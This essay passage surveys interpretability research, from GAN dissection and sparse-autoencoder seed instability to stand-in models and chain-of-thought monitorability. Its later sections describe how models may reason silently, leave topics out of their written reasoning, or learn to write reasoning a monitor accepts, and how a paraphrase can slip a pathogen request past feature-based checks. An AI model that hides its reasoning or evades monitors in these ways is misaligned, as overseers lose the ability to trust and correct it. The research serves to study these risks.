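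The kind of training can also affect what a network's units respond to. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compares supervised networks with 12 self-supervised ones, nearly all based on the same design, AlexNet. The self-supervised networks had many units that responded to textures but relatively few that responded to whole objects. All of these networks learned without rewards, so the comparison doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

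Other studies compare supervised learning with RL for different purposes. *Unsupervisedly Learned Representations* (2020) compares the accuracy and learning speed of same-sized networks trained on handwritten digits by each method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain*, Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2021) compared how well the two kinds of network predict brain activity. Both kinds performed similarly for early visual areas and the supervised network did better for higher ones, but a closer resemblance to the brain does not necessarily make a network easier to understand.

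Researchers could test whether training by reward makes agents harder to interpret. They could train an agent by RL, record its screens and actions, and train a second network of the same design to predict those actions from the screens. Both networks would then do the same task on the same images. If probes and edits worked equally well on both, over several seeds, the reward would not be what makes agents hard to interpret. Until someone runs this test, the game and the network's design remain possible explanations for any difference between agents and image classifiers.

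## Looking inside image generators and language models

When an engineer switches off part of an image generator, they can see what has gone missing from the picture, whereas doing the same to a classifier just changes a few probabilities. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) switched off parts of a GAN to find out whether it has separate parts for separate objects.

### Units for trees, tables and doors

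The researchers studied GANs, each trained on photographs of one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. Each unit in a middle layer of the generator produces a coarse map of the picture. They enlarged this map and marked the places where the unit was most active. A separate network, trained on labelled photographs, marked the pixels belonging to each object.

The score for how well a unit matched an object was the number of pixels that the unit marked and the object also covered, divided by the number in either area. If a unit marks 100 pixels, a table covers 100 and 50 are in both areas, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. One unit in the dining-room GAN scored 0.34 for tables of many colours, shapes and materials. Of the 512 units in its layer, 31 matched tables or parts of tables.

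The automatic labelling is fairly generous, because a unit needed only a score above 0.05 to get a label. Two areas of 100 pixels reach that with about ten pixels in common. Bau and colleagues therefore also asked people to describe what each of 512 units in a living-room GAN responded to. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, and the automatic label matched that word for 104 of them. The method can also miss clear patterns that the labelling network has no label for. One unit always responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture but got no confident label.

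A unit that is active wherever there are trees may not help draw them. To test this, Bau and colleagues took a GAN that generates images of churches and set its tree units to zero. The trees shrank or vanished, and the buildings stayed. In conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, and other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. The researchers suggest that the GAN had learned that a conference room must have chairs. Windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms.

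Bau and colleagues also tried adding objects. When they forced 20 door units on at one point in a church scene, a door appeared if the point was on a building, and its size and material suited the wall. No door appeared if the point was in the sky or on a tree. Later layers must suppress the signal, but the researchers could not say how.

The most practical result was a way to repair flawed images. In about ten minutes, a person could find 20 units that caused visible flaws. Switching these units off in the images where they were most active lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were switched off.

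These results are evidence against the view that GANs cannot be inspected. The method comes from work on supervised classifiers, where many units also match objects. Giving the discriminator statistics about the whole batch of images raised the number of different concepts matched by the generator's units by more than 40%. The experiment is more complicated for diffusion models, because an engineer also has to decide at which denoising steps to switch a unit off.

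### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Studying single units is a poor way to understand a language model because many units respond to unrelated kinds of text, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers usually address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the language model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list.

Let h be the numbers at one layer of the language model while it processes a token. The sparse autoencoder computes

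f = φ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂,

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are its own weights and biases. The list f is much longer than h, but nearly all its entries are zero. Training adjusts the weights so that ĥ comes close to h. Each entry of f is then a candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ gives the pattern that the feature adds to ĥ.

Developers can keep f sparse in two main ways. The TopK method keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The other method adds an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the entries, to the loss.

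Suppose h has only two numbers and the available patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first pattern plus 1.6 times the second, but it is also twice the third. Training a sparse autoencoder favors the second description because it uses one active feature instead of two. If training had never produced the third pattern, only the first description would have been available, and it would have reproduced the activity just as well.

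To label a feature, researchers usually give another language model passages in which the feature was active and ask it for a description. They then check how well the description predicts which new passages activate the feature.

### Retraining the autoencoder with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained sparse autoencoders on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, and the autoencoders learned different features. Some researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would yield a complete list of a model's features, which would require there to be a single correct list, so that engineers could search it for dangerous ones.

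Two autoencoders may store the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired each feature with its best match in the other autoencoder. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Most pairs were either clearly alike or clearly different, so the exact cutoff matters less.

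Two autoencoders trained from different random seeds on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. The share of features unique to one autoencoder fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight.

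At least some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The closest match to this feature in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but an engineer who trains only one autoencoder will probably miss some interpretable features.

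The overlap also depended on the settings. It rose with longer training and fell with a longer list of features or more features active at a time. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than those with TopK, and earlier studies of such autoencoders, with fewer features, had found over 90% overlap. Choosing the method carefully can therefore make the list more stable, although a shorter list may leave more out.

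A feature with no match in the second autoencoder may still be represented there, for example as several narrower features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not the one list the network really uses. The latent variables in variational autoencoders are ambiguous in a similar way.

The language model was frozen throughout, so all of this variation came from the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many minima of the autoencoder's loss. The autoencoder learns from fixed data without rewards or an adversary, and this kind of training is supposed to be repeatable.

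### Tracing a computation through a stand-in

Features show what a model represents at one layer. To find out how it gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out one task. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) cite a 2026 study that found Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as months.

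Tracing circuits in the original network does not yet scale to the largest models, so Anthropic's researchers used a substitute model in their 2025 work on circuit tracing. They replaced the parts of the original that are hardest to interpret with transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of a block of the model from the block's input, rather than to reproduce that input.

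In a simplified case, the tracing takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose feature A in an early layer adds the pattern (0.5, 1), multiplied by its activity, to the numbers that pass through the model. If its activity is 2, it adds (1, 2). Feature B in a later layer weights those two numbers by 1 and 0.4 and has a bias of −0.5. A therefore contributes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 to B, and B's activity is 1.3. Without A, B would get −0.5, which its activation function turns into zero. A researcher can follow such links from the words of the prompt to the answer and draw a diagram of the features that led to it.

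The diagram describes the stand-in, which only approximates the model. If the real block had added (1.1, 1.9), the researcher could correct the difference by adding (0.1, −0.1), and B would then receive 1.86. The extra 0.06 is unlabeled and unexplained, and the correction holds only for this prompt. Ladner and Althoff object that such corrections partly defeat the purpose, which was to find a mechanism that also works for the next prompt.

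### How far a stand-in can stray

Ladner and Althoff tested whether the same features stay active when a text is reworded but keeps its meaning. In five small open models, they compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists with 15 features in common score 15/25, or 0.6. The table gives the average over all layers.

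| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | Synonyms for all content words | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
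| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, swapping one word for a synonym replaced about nine of the 20 features, and rephrasing the sentence replaced about 15. Ladner and Althoff give an example of why this could be dangerous. The leading features of the original request concerned growing a pathogen, and someone checking them would have refused it. After a synonym swap, the leading features concerned workplace culture. The true worst cases may be worse than those in the table, since a search cannot try every paraphrase.

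But the stand-in may not cause all of this. The synonyms came from a dictionary database, and swapping in a dictionary synonym can change a sentence's meaning. The models themselves are also sensitive to small wording changes. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym changes, and in those cases a good stand-in should probably change too.

To separate the two problems, Ladner and Althoff measured how far the stand-in's output can differ from the model's. Testing examples can only show that the difference gets at least as large as the largest one found, so they also used formal verification, which proves a limit for every input in a given range. Suppose a block outputs x and its stand-in outputs 0.5x + 0.25. At x = 0.5 both output 0.5, so a test there would find no error. A verifier would prove that the error is at most 0.25 for all x from 0 to 1. The error reaches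 that limit at x = 0 and x = 1.

Ladner and Althoff applied this to one layer at a time, using a range of inputs built around each sentence and its paraphrases. In GPT-2, the error was substantial at every layer. At layer 1, they proved that no number in the autoencoder's output was off by more than about 1, but paraphrasing a sentence changed the model's own numbers by a similar amount. The error was larger in later layers, and they doubt that features there can be interpreted meaningfully. The largest observed errors grew along with the proven limits, so overestimation by the verifier can't explain the trend.

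Retraining GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier's limits built into the loss lowered the proven error by about 90%. The retrained version used only 14 active features on average, 81% fewer than before. Even so, only two or three of the 20 leading features were guaranteed to survive a paraphrase.

Despite the paper's title, these results don't prove that language models can't be interpreted. The bounds apply to particular stand-ins, mostly for GPT-2, a model from 2019. They also don't yet provide a guarantee for a whole model. That would require the range of outputs proved for each layer to fit inside the range of inputs assumed for the next, and at layer 6 the assumed input ranges were still about five times too small. Even a perfectly accurate stand-in could lack a feature for what an inspector is looking for.

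Ladner and Althoff mention another warning sign. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders got similar description scores whether the language models they were trained on had random weights or had been properly trained. Some saliency maps for classifiers had failed a similar test.

### Which of these limits apply to supervised classifiers

GPT-2 and Pythia learned only by predicting the next token, without any reinforcement learning. Their opacity therefore can't come from rewards. Most of the problems should also carry over to an image classifier:

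- A sparse autoencoder for a classifier would have the same form of loss, with many minima, because it only sees lists of numbers and has to reproduce them. The share of features that return with a new seed might be higher or lower than 30–42%, but labels on the original photographs would not remove the ambiguity.
- A stand-in for a classifier is an approximation too, and a good match on ordinary photographs does not limit its error on unusual ones.
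- Small changes to the input can upset explanations of ordinary networks. Ladner and Althoff took their premise from earlier work on that problem.

Researchers have already found circuits with proven guarantees in image models, but formal verification gets harder as networks grow. A small classifier is therefore easier to check than a large language model. A small policy network would have the same advantage, so a standard based on ease of verification would have to limit network size instead of excluding a kind of training.

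### Whether written reasoning mentions what swayed the answer

Some language models write out their reasoning, which gives inspectors a text to read that ordinary image classifiers don't produce. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring this chain of thought for misbehaviour could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final answers. The text is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer.

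In one test of this, an experimenter adds a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. A model that switches on 100 questions and mentions the cue on 60 of them would score 60%.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave such a test to three models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. All three were much more reliable at describing the cues that had influenced them than any of the ordinary chatbots in the comparison, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make models harder to interpret.

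The comparison can't show that RL caused the gap, because the reasoning models also write much more before they answer, which gives them more chances to mention a cue. Chua and Evans add that their tasks are artificial and cover only one aspect of faithfulness. They also found some evidence that reward models, which score answers by imitating human preferences, make the reasoning less faithful. Ordinary chatbots are trained heavily on such scores, so the type of reward may explain part of the gap.

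*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines RL with automatically checked answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The models' written reasoning often, but not always, became more informative early in training, and the result depended strongly on the training data. These improvements were separate from gains in the models' ability.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor when the reward doesn't match what the developers wanted. The paper also lists other ways training could cause this problem. Developers might penalise a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, which can teach the model to write reasoning that the monitor accepts. They might accidentally pass the reasoning to the program that grades the answers. Even if they grade only the final answer, training can still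 change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

Most of these are choices about what to reward. An engineer who wants readable reasoning can withhold it from the grader, but that alone does not remove the risk from the shared weights.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Written reasoning is also less informative if a model can do without it. A person who multiplies 17 by 24 in their head, for example, leaves no record of the steps. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examined how well models solve problems when they may not write out any reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning contains, for instance when told to leave something out. Either ability could make monitoring harder.

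The two abilities had different sources. Problem-solving without written reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity fell, and with some changes to the network's design. The base model is the language model before fine-tuning and RL. Its perplexity is e raised to the average next-token loss. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, the same as for a random choice among eight tokens. The main training phase is designed solely to reduce this number.

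A model's control over its written reasoning, however, could increase with RL and with training on text written by other models. RL could therefore also make models harder to monitor, but the ability to reason silently grows with the phase of training that most resembles supervised learning. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they still expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve.

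draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity become models that can do more without written reasoning. It is a correlation, and newer models tend to differ from older ones in many respects at once. The post also points to designs that could add to the effect, such as looped transformers, which pass each token through the same layers several times. More computation then takes place between one written word and the next.

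Losses published by several developers can be used to partly separate the two phases of training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared such losses with scores on a general index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on the index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137.

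Kaplan argued that RL can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, so a limit on that loss would not contain the risks. Based on the figures, if silent reasoning depends mainly on pretraining, GPT-4.5 should do better than o1 when neither is allowed to write anything down, although o1 is the stronger model overall. Much of what RL added to o1 would then be visible in its text. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without showing it, and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its written reasoning on request better than earlier models did.

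The UK's AI Security Institute tested unreleased models and likewise reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

A model that can leave a topic out of its written reasoning when told to may never do so unprompted. But a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether anything is missing. They would have to compare it with evidence from inside the network, and the features found there depend partly on the autoencoder's random seed.
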